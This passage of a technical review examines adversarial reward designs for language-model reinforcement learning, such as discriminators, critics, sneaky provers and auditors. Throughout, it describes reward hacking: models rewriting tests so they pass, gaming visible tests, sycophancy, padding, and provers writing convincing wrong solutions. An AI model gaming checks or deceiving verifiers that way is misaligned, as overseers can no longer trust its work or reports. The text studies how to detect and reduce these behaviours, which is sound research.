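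Long before VARL, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the sign of a discriminator reward can distort the behavior of simulated agents rewarded at every step. With −log(1 − D), which is always positive, an agent could earn more by circling near the expert's path than by reaching the goal. With log D, which is always negative, agents had a reason to end the episode early. VARL gives a single reward for the whole output, which removes the incentive to keep going.

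The sign also matters because a gate turns a constant added to the discriminator's reward into an extra reward for passing. GRPO normally cancels such a constant by subtracting the group's mean, but behind a gate only passing outputs receive it. The choice of g therefore sets a weight between the two rewards, although Damani and colleagues present gating as a way to avoid choosing one. For example, replacing D with D + 1 would put more weight on correctness.

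They used g(D) = D in every experiment, so their argument for it is theoretical. In control tasks, the choice of g clearly affects results. Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose and refine reward functions, and the best one outperformed the standard choices on tasks that were not used in the search.

### Adding or multiplying

Suppose that a hack always passes the check but the discriminator recognizes it and gives it D = 0.02. An honest attempt passes one time in five and has D = 0.5. The average rewards are:

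| Reward | Hack | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| pass + D | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| pass × D | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| pass × (1 + D) | 1.02 | 0.30 |

If the two rewards are added, a hack still gets the full point for passing, so the generator learns to hack. Developers could give D more weight, but the weight would have to exceed 1.67 for honest attempts to earn more than hacks, and a natural-looking failure would then earn more than 0.83. The required weight would also change during training, since it depends on how often honest attempts succeed.

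Multiplying the task reward by the discriminator's score gives the honest attempt five times the reward of the hack. This advantage disappears if honest attempts pass less than 4% of the time, or if the discriminator's score for the hack rises to 0.1. Multiplying therefore works best on tasks that the generator can already do occasionally.

The last row resembles a formula in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning. The formula gives a correct answer its full reward and adds secondary rewards, such as one for keeping costs low, only if the answer is right. In a search agent, this stopped wrong answers from earning secondary rewards. The design is sensible when the check is trustworthy, but a hack that passes the check still gets the full reward for correctness.

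Rewards can also be multiplied by adding their logarithms, because log a + log b = log(ab). *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) sums transformed rewards so that an answer has to do well on both. This outperformed the paper's baseline combination method.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, worked out what GRPO does with each kind of reward. Their second reward favours short answers and has no discriminator, but the algebra is the same. If R is the task reward, S the second reward and λ its weight, then adding them makes an answer's advantage proportional to

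(R − mean of R) + λ × (S − mean of S)

If the two rewards are added, the task term is zero when every answer in a group fails, and the update favours the shortest answer. If they are multiplied, every answer in that group earns 0 and the generator learns nothing. In experiments, the added reward quickly shortened the answers and damaged task performance at every weight tested. The multiplied reward raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41.0% to 44.0% compared with ordinary GRPO, using about a third fewer tokens. However, gating the length term on correctness does not guarantee that accuracy is preserved, as a rival method that penalized length only in correct answers lowered MATH500 accuracy from 87.2% to 60.5% at one setting.

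GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the benefit of multiplying the task reward by the discriminator's score. In a group with one hack rewarded 0.02 and seven honest failures rewarded 0, ordinary GRPO gives the hack an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the group's only correct answer. VARL leaves out the division, so the hack's advantage is only +0.0175.

Multiplying the rewards also doesn't stop the generator from gaming the second one. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplied a quality reward by a measure of how much an answer differed from others to the same prompt. When that measure counted word sequences that no other answer contained, models solving maths problems switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was. Their accuracy was slightly lower than with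 the quality reward alone. A classifier that compared meanings worked much better. With that classifier, multiplying beat adding by two points on one chatbot benchmark and made little difference on others.

Damani and colleagues compared adding the discriminator's reward to the task reward with multiplying the two. In bug fixing, both methods worked about equally well, because the discriminator's reward rises smoothly as edits get smaller and doesn't conflict with passing the tests. In Countdown-Code, a task with an easy and obvious hack, multiplying worked much better.

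### Bug fixes and stories

The bug-fixing experiment used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a human repair. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B, was instructed not to rewrite the code from scratch, but it learned to do so anyway when trained by reinforcement learning on the tests alone. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as training on the tests alone, while keeping its edits close in size to the human repairs. Fine-tuning on the repairs, or training with the discriminator alone, produced small edits but hardly improved accuracy.

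In one example, the faulty program used the wrong operator for powers and stored the result of Python's in-place sort, which returns nothing. The fine-tuned model corrected the operator but missed the sorting mistake. The model trained only on tests replaced the whole program with another incorrect one. VARL's model corrected both mistakes and left the rest of the program unchanged.

There is no real test of correctness for stories, so the task reward was based on whether a frozen language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, preferred the generator's story to a human one from an online writing forum. GPT-5.5 did the final judging with a different prompt. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, but training on Gemini's preference alone did slightly better.

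But more than half of the judge-only model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. Roughly 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from people or from VARL. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human mix on 15 such features. Some of these features, including tone and originality, overlap with the descriptions that VARL's discriminator received, so the test somewhat favours VARL. A different model labelled the features, which at least rules out the explanation that the generator had merely learned to fool Gemini, which wrote the descriptions.

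### A test that the generator can rewrite

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment that makes reward hacking easy to measure. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, and it returns two files, its solution and the test. The reward comes from running the returned test on the returned solution, so the model can earn it by solving the problem or by rewriting the test so that everything passes. Researchers can measure true accuracy separately with the original test.

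Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which hacked the test, and then compared several ways of training it further. With the returned test as the only reward, the model hacked more than 96% of the time, whether there was no KL penalty or one with a coefficient of 0.001 or 0.01. The model trained with VARL hacked 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a model trained on the original test.

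The paper attributes the KL penalty's failure to its working token by token, while hacking is a property of the whole output. The penalty was also far too small. If the reference model hacks with probability s, a generator that always hacks in the same way has a KL divergence of log(1/s) from it. For s = 10% that is 2.3, so with a coefficient of 0.01 the penalty is 0.023, while going from a 20% pass rate to 100% raises the reward by 0.8. Even at s = 1%, the penalty would be only 0.046. To cancel the 0.8 gain at s = 10%, the coefficient would have to be about 0.35, almost nine times the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and it would also penalize useful changes.

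### When the examples contain the hack

VARL's 1% hacking rate is harder to explain than it looks, because a tenth of its demonstrations hacked too. Suppose the discriminator could see only whether an output hacks. If 1% of the generator's outputs do, the ideal score for a hack is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91

and the ideal score for an honest output is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48. (Counting only passing outputs, as VARL's discriminator does, lowers the first figure to about 0.86.) A hack always passes, so it earns about 0.9. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of passing earns 0.29 on average. The theory therefore predicts pressure back towards hacking.

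The pressure to hack stops when hacks and honest attempts earn the same average reward. If honest attempts pass 60% of the time, this happens when about 21% of passing outputs are hacks, twice the share in the demonstrations, because hacks never fail. If honest attempts pass only 20% of the time, as they did at the start of VARL's training, it happens at about 61%.

In the actual run, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacking became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the generator had produced the output. The formula allows this effect to reduce hacking, but only down to the balance point.

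Something else must have kept the hacking rate at 1%. The generator's hacks may have differed in wording from o4-mini's, which would let the discriminator tell them apart. The discriminator also trained partly on stored outputs from earlier in the run, including old hacks. And the run lasted only about 97 generator updates, so a generator that rarely hacked had little time to rediscover that hacking earned reward. These effects could all wear off in a longer run.

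The two rewards can catch different faults. If a demonstration contains a wrong answer that the check catches, the gate stops the generator from earning reward by copying it. If the generator finds an exploit that no demonstration contains, the discriminator can penalize it. Neither reward reliably discourages a fault that passes the check and appears in the demonstrations.

Removing such faults beforehand is safer. Khalifa and colleagues found that about 1.2% of o4-mini's passing demonstrations contained hacks of the test. After fine-tuning on these demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B learned during reinforcement learning to hack 96% of the time, which it had not done without the fine-tuning. When they removed the hacks first, without using a discriminator, hacking stayed near zero and true accuracy reached about 78%, the best result among the remedies they tried. In a separate test with 2,000 demonstrations,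 models generally began hacking sooner when 10% or 20% of the demonstrations were hacks than when 5% were.

Filtering requires knowing what the fault looks like. In Countdown-Code, software can find most hacks by comparing files. A habit such as a teacher's overconfidence is much harder to filter out. Damani and colleagues didn't compare clean and contaminated demonstrations, so it is unclear how much VARL depended on the 90% that were honest.

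### Playing along with a melody

Adding the rewards can work when the task reward is graded and the exploit gives only a small advantage. Wu and colleagues did this in GAPT (generative adversarial post-training), the music system whose generator otherwise learned to repeat a few safe chords. The generator accompanies a live melody and has to choose each chord before hearing the next note. Its reward is

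coherence + rule penalties − log(1 − D)

with equal weights. The coherence score comes from learned models that judge whether a melody and its chords belong together. The rules penalize invalid output, silence, stopping early and playing one chord more than four times in a row. A generator can satisfy all of that by alternating between two harmless chords.

Because the discriminator keeps updating, repetition lowers this reward. If a chord progression makes up 5% of the human examples, its ideal reward is 1.79 when it makes up 1% of the generator's output, but only 0.08 when it makes up 60%.

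The table shows results on test melodies and on a separate collection that the accompaniment model never trained on. Harmony is the share of melody time when the note belongs to the chord. Diversity is an estimate of the number of distinct patterns.

| Training | Harmony, test | Diversity, test | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human music only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
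| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Human music | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

GAPT restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. Over three training runs of each version, test diversity averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without, a difference several times the variation between runs. The gain in harmony was smaller and less certain. Replacing PPO with a version of GRPO produced similar results. The diversity measure relies on part of a coherence model that also supplied rewards, but both versions trained against that model, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

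The music from the run without a discriminator became repetitive even though that run had a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and a bonus for varied choices. By the same log(1/s) calculation, if safe progressions made up 5% of the reference model's output, the penalty for playing nothing else would be 0.001 × log 20, or about 0.003. A penalty like this discourages chords that the reference model would rarely play, but it hardly discourages playing common ones all the time. A larger coefficient might have preserved more variety, but Wu and colleagues did not test one in this comparison.

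Twelve experienced musicians also played with three systems without knowing which was which. GAPT had the highest average rating on all three questions. It scored significantly higher than ReaLchords, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning, on adapting quickly and giving players a sense of control, but not on matching the melody. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The study is stronger evidence for GAPT as a whole than for its discriminator, because GAPT also trained on more music and had a bonus for variety.

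GAPT also shows the weakness of adding rewards. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties, the generator produced sequences that weren't even valid chords. The human examples contain no such sequences, so the discriminator should have scored them very low. Presumably the gain in coherence reward outweighed the loss in realism reward, as with the hack that earned 1.02. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output recovered nearly all of the original performance. Doubling the discriminator's weight, by contrast, lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and didn't increase diversity.

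### What the discriminator should read

A discriminator uses whatever difference is easiest to find. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs the full text of each story, it relied heavily on length. The generator's stories then swung between long and short as the two models adapted to each other, and the task reward ended up lower. Using Gemini's descriptions instead of the full text made training steadier and the reward higher. In PARED, updating the discriminator had been enough to control length, but length was one of only eight features there, whereas raw text contains far more superficial differences that a large language model can use.

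GAPT's discriminator takes only the chords as input. When it also took the melody, test diversity fell from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony from 0.497 to 0.467. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator memorized particular pairings of melody and chords from the training data, and so rewarded the generator less for sounding natural in general.

Hiding information from the discriminator also has a drawback, because the generator gets no reward for imitating what is hidden. In the bug-fixing and Countdown-Code experiments, VARL's discriminator did not receive the reasoning that came before the answer. A generator could therefore reason in a way no person would and get the same reward, as long as the final files looked right.

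## Training a critic or an opponent that looks for faults

A discriminator penalizes an output for looking unlike the examples, even when it is correct. A critic has to find an actual fault, and a deceptive opponent has to produce a fault that a judge misses.

### Checking only the likeliest faults

*RLAC* is designed for outputs that have to meet many requirements. An eight-sentence biography makes about 30 separate factual claims, which take a lot of work to check, and a program may have to handle endless inputs, which can't all be tested. If each requirement scores 1 when met and 0 when not, an output is fully correct only when its lowest score is 1, so it is enough to check the requirement most likely to fail. The critic learns to find that requirement.

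The critic earns 1 if the outside validator confirms the fault it names; otherwise the generator earns 1. The other model earns 0. Both models then learn by direct preference optimization from pairs of passing and failing outputs and pairs of upheld and rejected criticisms.

Suppose 3 of a biography's 30 claims are false. Checking four claims at random would find at least one false claim only 36% of the time, while a perfect critic would find one with a single check. In the experiments, the generator wrote ten biographies of each of 120 people per round, and the critic named four doubtful claims in each. A round therefore took 4,800 checks, compared with about 36,000 to check every claim.

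The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies of 50 other people, written by Qwen3-4B. FactTune-FS is an earlier method that checks every claim, and ArmoRM is an ordinary frozen reward model.

| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% | n/a |
| ArmoRM | 21.0 | 10.0 | 67.7% | n/a |
| FactTune-FS | 20.7 | 6.0 | 77.5% | 341,657 |
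| RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% | 48,000 |
| RLAC, frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% | not given |
| RLAC, random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% | not given |

RLAC was slightly more accurate than FactTune-FS and used about a seventh as many validator calls. Over three training runs each, RLAC averaged 83.1% and FactTune-FS 79.3%, a gap about twice the variation between runs. With the larger Qwen3-8B, RLAC scored 88.9% and FactTune-FS 86.7%, and FactTune-FS needed 5.7 times as many calls. Results were similar for articles on medical conditions. These counts exclude the computation needed to train and run the critic, so the total saving is smaller.

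Training against the frozen critic gave the highest share of correct claims, but only because the generator wrote less, and it made fewer correct claims than before training. The generator also learned to avoid the faults that this critic tends to name. The share of the frozen critic's accusations that the validator rejected rose quickly to about 81%, compared with about 60% for the updated critic by round 16.

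A perfect critic would have stopped RLAC's training. Even at the end, the generator's biographies contained three to five wrong claims on average, so a critic that always found one would have failed nearly every biography, leaving the generator almost no successes to compare with its failures. The method works partly because the critic misses some errors, and it would suit a generator that is already right fairly often.

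In programming, the gains were small. RLAC trained on 2,000 problems and averaged 56.6% over nine test scores, up from 55.1%. AceCoder-Rule, which runs a fixed set of tests, reached 55.9% after training on about 22,000 problems. RLAC ran 192,000 test cases and AceCoder-Rule ran 7.86 million, but unit tests take little compute, so running fewer of them matters less than training on fewer problems. Freezing the critic lowered the score on the HumanEval benchmark from 93.3% to 92.1%, a difference of two problems out of 164.

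### Why false accusations don't pay

Without the validator, the critic could win by calling everything wrong. In the biography task, the critic has to quote a claim and give the number of the sentence that contains it. Software first checks that the claim is in that sentence, so the critic can't invent an error. FactScore, a tool that compares claims with Wikipedia, then checks whether the claim is true. If it is, the critic gets no reward and the generator gets one.

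In one example, the generator wrote about the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud. The untrained critic objected to the statement that she is a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it objected to the statement that she led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, because the prayer took place in a church hall.

For code, the critic supplies only an input. The software runs a reference program on that input to get the expected output, then runs the generator's program on the same input. The critic doesn't determine the correct output, and it gets no reward for an input that the reference program can't handle.

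This method depends on the validator's accuracy. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the generator ended up slightly worse than it started. Consistent mistakes could do more damage than random ones, because the critic can learn to exploit them. Suppose all 30 claims in a biography are true but FactScore wrongly rejects two of them. Checking every claim would still give the biography a score of 93%. A critic that has learned which kinds of true claim FactScore rejects would name one of those two every time, and the biography would fail. The critic also isn't rewarded for naming errors that the validator misses, so the generator isn't trained to stop making them.

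The experiments would not have revealed either problem, because FactScore also did the final grading. The code validator also has a weakness, because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote its reference programs and the researchers kept those that passed the dataset's existing tests. The critic is rewarded for finding inputs that those tests don't cover, where the reference programs are least reliable. Errors in the reference programs can't have been severe, because using GPT-4o's programs instead gave almost the same average, 56.5%, and the final benchmarks have their own tests.

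### Provers that help and provers that deceive

Earlier work trains the judge on deliberately misleading answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied a side effect of rewarding a model only for correct final answers. The model's solutions to school arithmetic problems became longer and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was right.

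Their remedy has three roles. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince a much smaller verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earns reward for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier learns from the answer key to predict whether a solution is correct. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier from the same starting point on an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions from all the earlier provers, then trained the provers against it.

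To compute the provers' rewards, Kirchner and colleagues took the verifier's score for each solution and subtracted the average score for a group of solutions. A solution below the average got −1 whether or not its answer was correct. A solution 0.6 above the average gave the helpful prover +0.6 if its answer was correct and −0.6 if it was wrong, and gave the sneaky prover the opposite. Giving a fixed penalty for any answer that didn't fit the prover's role worked worse. The researchers suspect that the two provers drifted into different styles under that reward, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about correctness.

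Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct.

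The helpful prover's solutions were still correct less often than those of a model trained for correctness alone, by roughly 60% to 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's training compute made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict its mistakes.

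Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to remove the legibility tax by separating solving from explaining, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They trained a solver for correctness and froze it, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with the solver's 57.0%. A prover trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%, though part of that gap may be because it had no space to reason before writing its proof.

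Kim and Lee did no human study, so it is unknown whether the translations are easier for people to check. When the solver is wrong, which happens 43% of the time, the reward also still gives the translator a reason to avoid the least convincing accounts of the wrong answer. A faithful translation gets −2 if it scores below the group's average, but loses at most about 1.7 if it scores above.

### Corrupting one step at a time

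*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* applies the deceptive role to single steps of reasoning. In its method, APRM, one model rewrites correct steps from a mathematics dataset and a reward model judges them. The payoffs are:

| Rewritten step | Reward model's verdict | Corrupting model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
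| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

A rule-based program determines whether the rewritten step is wrong. It compares the step with the original using methods such as symbolic algebra, numerical evaluation and text similarity, and does not use a language model. Half of the reward model's training examples are original steps, and the rest come from current and past versions of the corrupting model.

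The errors became subtler over time. In a problem about a die whose faces change after the first roll, an early corruption miscounted the odd faces. A later one had correct arithmetic but took a plain average of two probabilities, 1/3 and 1/6, even though the second case was twice as likely as the first, which gave 1/4 instead of the correct 2/9.

The researchers used the finished reward model to choose among up to five candidates for each step of a solution. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best rival reward model, ReST-MCTS, across four solvers and five benchmarks, but the gain calculated from the individual scores is 2.3 points. The largest error is in ReST-MCTS's average for the solver Gemma-3-27B, which the paper lists as 72.6 although the five scores average 79.9. The paper's argument that ordinary reward models stop helping stronger solvers depends on that figure.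 With the corrected average, ReST-MCTS still helps this solver.

The gains also varied by benchmark. APRM was level with ReST-MCTS or slightly behind on MATH500, which resembles the training data, but about five points ahead on OlympiadBench. This fits the idea that training on varied errors helps the reward model with unfamiliar problems. The reward model still missed some kinds of error, such as applying a theorem whose conditions don't hold.

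Gemma-3-12B, trained with GRPO, averaged 56.9% on the same five benchmarks when the reward came from APRM's reward model, compared with 52.5% with ReST-MCTS's reward model and 49.8% with a reward for correct final answers. These final scores don't show whether the generator had begun to exploit the reward model.

### The convergence result and its assumptions

Opposed learners can chase each other in cycles. APRM's answer is to give each player a KL penalty and a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and to use an optimizer that takes the previous gradient into account. Write z for the two players' policies together, and F(z) for the gradients of their objectives with the signs reversed. The update is

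next z = z − η × (2F(z) − F(previous z))

where η is the learning rate. The theorem says that z approaches a unique Nash equilibrium, a point where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. The squared distance to it after t steps is at most C × ρ^t, for some constant C and some ρ below 1. If ρ were 0.9, the bound would shrink to 1% of its initial value in 44 steps.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. F must not change too abruptly, and it must be strongly monotone, meaning that for some positive μ and any two points x and y,

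(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ μ × ‖x − y‖²

Roughly, the two players' combined updates must always pull toward the equilibrium. Penalties that make each player's objective curve downward in its own policy don't guarantee this in general, although the APRM paper infers it from them. Suppose one player chooses a number x and earns 3xy − x², and the other chooses y and earns 3xy − y². Both rewards curve downward in the player's own choice, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. But from x = y = 1, each player gains by raising its number, and both numbers keep climbing. In a zero-sum game, the interaction terms would cancel and the inference would hold. APRM's game is not zero-sum, so the penalties would have to be strong enough to outweigh the interaction.

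Even then, the theorem would apply to policies that the players can adjust directly with exact gradients. Real training uses samples to adjust neural network weights. The researchers don't claim to have found the equilibrium. The experiments are better evidence that the stabilizers help. Removing both the special optimizer and the bonus for variety lowered accuracy by about seven points on three benchmarks.

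### Training an auditor, then freezing it

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) freeze the reward model and train a second model, the "Auditor", to detect when a generator is exploiting it. In the first stage, a "Hacker" earns reward for responses that the reward model scores highly and the Auditor rates as genuine. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuine. It trains on responses that people preferred, labelled genuine, and on the Hacker's current and past responses, labelled exploits.

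In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues discard the Hacker, freeze the Auditor and train a new generator with the reward

reward model's score × A^γ

where γ is 2 or 3. In one test, the reward model gave genuine responses 0.91 on average and exploits 0.89, so it could hardly distinguish them. The Auditor gave them 0.82 and 0.19. With γ = 2, a response with the average genuine scores would keep a reward of about 0.61 and one with the average exploit scores about 0.03. As with VARL's gate, this works only if the scores are never negative.

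The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in three settings: flattering users by agreeing with them, padding summaries, and passing visible tests without solving the programming problem. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | ROUGE-L | Gamed solutions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 36.2% | 41.3 | 148 | 21.4 | 4.2% | 28.5% |
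| Reward model alone | 72.4% | 76.8 | 347 | 23.1 | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| With KL penalty | 58.3% | 68.2 | 268 | 22.8 | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| With Auditor | 38.4% | 77.2 | 162 | 24.1 | 19.6% | 35.8% |

The Auditor removed most of the exploitation without making the generator less useful, and it outperformed every other defence in the comparison. But its labels are based only on where a response came from, and nobody checks whether each response is an exploit. If the Hacker writes a good answer, the Auditor learns to classify it as an exploit. In this respect the Auditor is a discriminator, and it may partly be detecting text that is unlike the preferred examples.

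Beigi and colleagues argue that the frozen Auditor stays reliable in the second stage because it has already trained against a model that was trying to evade it, and ordinary training should test it less severely. They also want to keep the generator's training target fixed. The first argument is doubtful because A multiplies the reward, so the new generator, like the Hacker, gains by raising A. The KL coefficient is also halved in the second stage, which leaves the generator freer to move, although the learning rate is halved too. Finally, the Auditor could learn from the Hacker's successful evasions, but once frozen it can't learn from the generator's.

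The Auditor remained useful for the length of these runs. Measures of real quality stayed much closer to the reward with the Auditor than without it, but almost a fifth of the programs still gamed the tests, nearly five times the rate before reinforcement learning. A direct test of whether the Auditor stays useful would measure its accuracy on the new generator's responses throughout a longer run.

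The Auditor is also less reliable on exploits of a kind it hasn't trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was given pairs of responses, one genuine and one an exploit. It ranked them correctly 82% of the time when the exploit was sycophancy, 77% when it was padding and 58% when it was gamed code, where guessing would give 50%. When this Auditor guided training on code, 48.2% of solutions gamed the tests, about the same as with a KL penalty.

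### Who supplies the truth, and what happens to the opponent

| System | Source of truth | Kept after the game | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAC | Wikipedia-based checker or reference programs | Generator | Critic, no longer needed |
| Prover-verifier game | Answer key | Helpful prover and verifier | Sneaky prover, in the same weights as the helpful one |
| APRM | Worked solutions and a rule-based comparison | Reward model | Corrupting model, no longer needed |
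| Adversarial Reward Auditing | Origin of each response | Auditor | Hacker, discarded |

An answer key is the hardest of these sources to game, but it covers only the final answer and exists for few tasks. RLAC's validator can judge parts of a free-form text, but it makes mistakes. APRM can judge individual steps only because it has a correct version of each one to compare with. Adversarial Reward Auditing needs the least outside information, only preference data, so its labels are the least trustworthy.

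RLAC's critic can be discarded after training because the generator is the finished product. APRM's reward model and the Auditor still have to score another model's outputs. If that model trains on their scores, it becomes a new opponent, but neither scorer is updated in response. Both scorers have been hardened by adversarial training, but like any frozen reward model, they risk being exploited in a long enough run.

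The sneaky prover is harder to remove because Kirchner and colleagues used one model for both provers and changed only the prompt. The model that explains its work clearly was therefore also trained to write convincing wrong solutions. Developers could delete the sneaky prover if it were a separate model, and the researchers did train separate sneaky provers to test their verifiers.

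## Keeping the two models in balance

When two models learn from each other, every update to one changes the problem the other has to solve. Training may therefore never settle, even if each model's updates are sensible.

A game with only two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a generator writes stories and a discriminator penalizes them for their length. Let x be how much longer the stories are than human ones, and y the penalty for each unit of extra length. The total penalty is

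V = xy

The generator changes x to lower V, and the discriminator changes y to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the stories have human length and the discriminator ignores length. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

next x = x − 0.1y

next y = y + 0.1x

Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the penalty rises and the stories get shorter. Once they are too short, the discriminator lowers the penalty until it becomes a reward for length, and the stories get longer again. One full cycle takes about 63 updates.

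Each cycle is also wider than the last. Squaring the two new values and adding them gives 1.01 × (x² + y²), so every update multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005. After 1,000 updates, the distance has grown roughly 145-fold. The growth depends on the product of the two step sizes, so halving the discriminator's steps slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If the players take turns, as they do in most co-trained systems, the distance stops growing but the cycling continues.

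An optimistic update turns the spiral inward by allowing for how the gradient has just changed:

next x = x − 0.1 × (2y − previous y)

next y = y + 0.1 × (2x − previous x)

If the penalty has been rising, the generator responds as though the penalty were already a little higher, so it changes direction earlier. With this update, the distance from equilibrium in this game shrinks by about 0.5% per update, to about 0.6% of its original value after 1,000 updates. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses this kind of update, although its convergence proof also requires other assumptions.

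Results from the toy game aren't guaranteed to hold for language models, whose training involves billions of weights, gradients estimated from samples and often a game that isn't zero-sum. Noise is a particular problem for optimistic updates, which use twice the current gradient estimate minus the previous one. If the errors in successive estimates are independent, this combination has five times the variance of a single estimate.

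### Preventing one model from overpowering the other

Cycling requires a generator that can respond to the discriminator. If the discriminator is far ahead, the generator may have almost nothing to learn from. Suppose all of the generator's outputs are obvious fakes, with D between 0.01 and 0.02. With the common reward −log(1 − D), they all receive between 0.010 and 0.020. GRPO would enlarge these differences by dividing by the standard deviation, but differences this small may be mostly noise. A discriminator that is far behind is no better, because its scores are close to arbitrary.

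Developers can prepare one or both models before the main run and control how often the second model updates. The table shows what four systems do.

| System | Preparation | Updates during the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Tango | Verifier trains alone for 40 steps | Three generator updates for each verifier update |
| GAD | Both models train for one pass through the data | Both models update at every step |
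| VARL | Discriminator trains alone for 20 steps | Discriminator updates only when its accuracy on the latest outputs is below 80% |
| GAPT | No separate stage | One discriminator update for every five generator updates during the first 200 steps, then only when the average discriminator reward exceeds 1.0 |

The number of updates is a poor guide to how fast each model learns, because the two models' learning rates can differ. VARL uses the same learning rate for both, while GAPT's discriminator has a peak learning rate 180 times its generator's. The time the discriminator spends training before the generator starts learning from it also varies widely. Fanconi and colleagues used 250 steps.

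*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* tested GAD's preparation separately, using a 7-billion-parameter student. The table shows the scores GPT-4o gave on the chat prompts and the average it gave across the other three test sets.

| Training | Chat | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD, both models prepared | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD, neither model prepared | 49.7 | 49.7 |
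| GAD, only the student prepared | 49.0 | 47.7 |

An unprepared discriminator did more harm to a prepared student than to an unprepared one. With that discriminator, the prepared student ended up slightly worse than with fine-tuning alone. This supports the idea that the models need to be evenly matched, although the differences are small and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs. Doubling the discriminator's size to 14 billion parameters lowered this student's chat score by only 0.3 points, so a larger discriminator doesn't necessarily overpower the student.

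VARL and GAPT both pause the discriminator, but at different points. In VARL, Damani and colleagues train it until it classifies 80% of outputs correctly, which keeps it well above chance. GAPT freezes it until the generator's reward, −log(1 − D), reaches 1.0. The reward is 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 1.0 when D is about 0.63, so the discriminator resumes training only when it typically rates the generator's music as more likely human than not.

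GAPT's discriminator updated only 67 times during 1,000 generator updates, and 40 of those came in the first 200 steps. Over the remaining 800 steps, it updated about once every 30 generator updates on average. If the generator can learn an exploit quickly, it could take advantage of the discriminator's weaknesses before the next discriminator update.

The figure of 0.63 also applies only if all outputs look equally convincing. If half have D = 0.05 and half have D = 0.86, the average reward is 1.01 even though the average D is only 0.46. Some very convincing outputs can therefore trigger an update while many others are still obvious fakes.

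GAD never pauses its discriminator's training, and in the run that Ma and colleagues measured, the discriminator identified the teacher's response 89% of the time. Although this figure is above VARL's limit, the two aren't directly comparable, because choosing between two responses is easier than classifying one. If the scores of teacher and student responses followed bell curves of equal width, 89% accuracy on pairs would correspond to about 81% on single responses. A discriminator can evidently be this accurate and still provide a useful reward, as long as it ranks the student's responses sensibly.

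Damani and colleagues say they reduced instability but did not eliminate it. They also found that their Llama story generator needed a KL penalty to train stably. A small penalty may do little to prevent reward hacking but still help by limiting how fast the generator changes.

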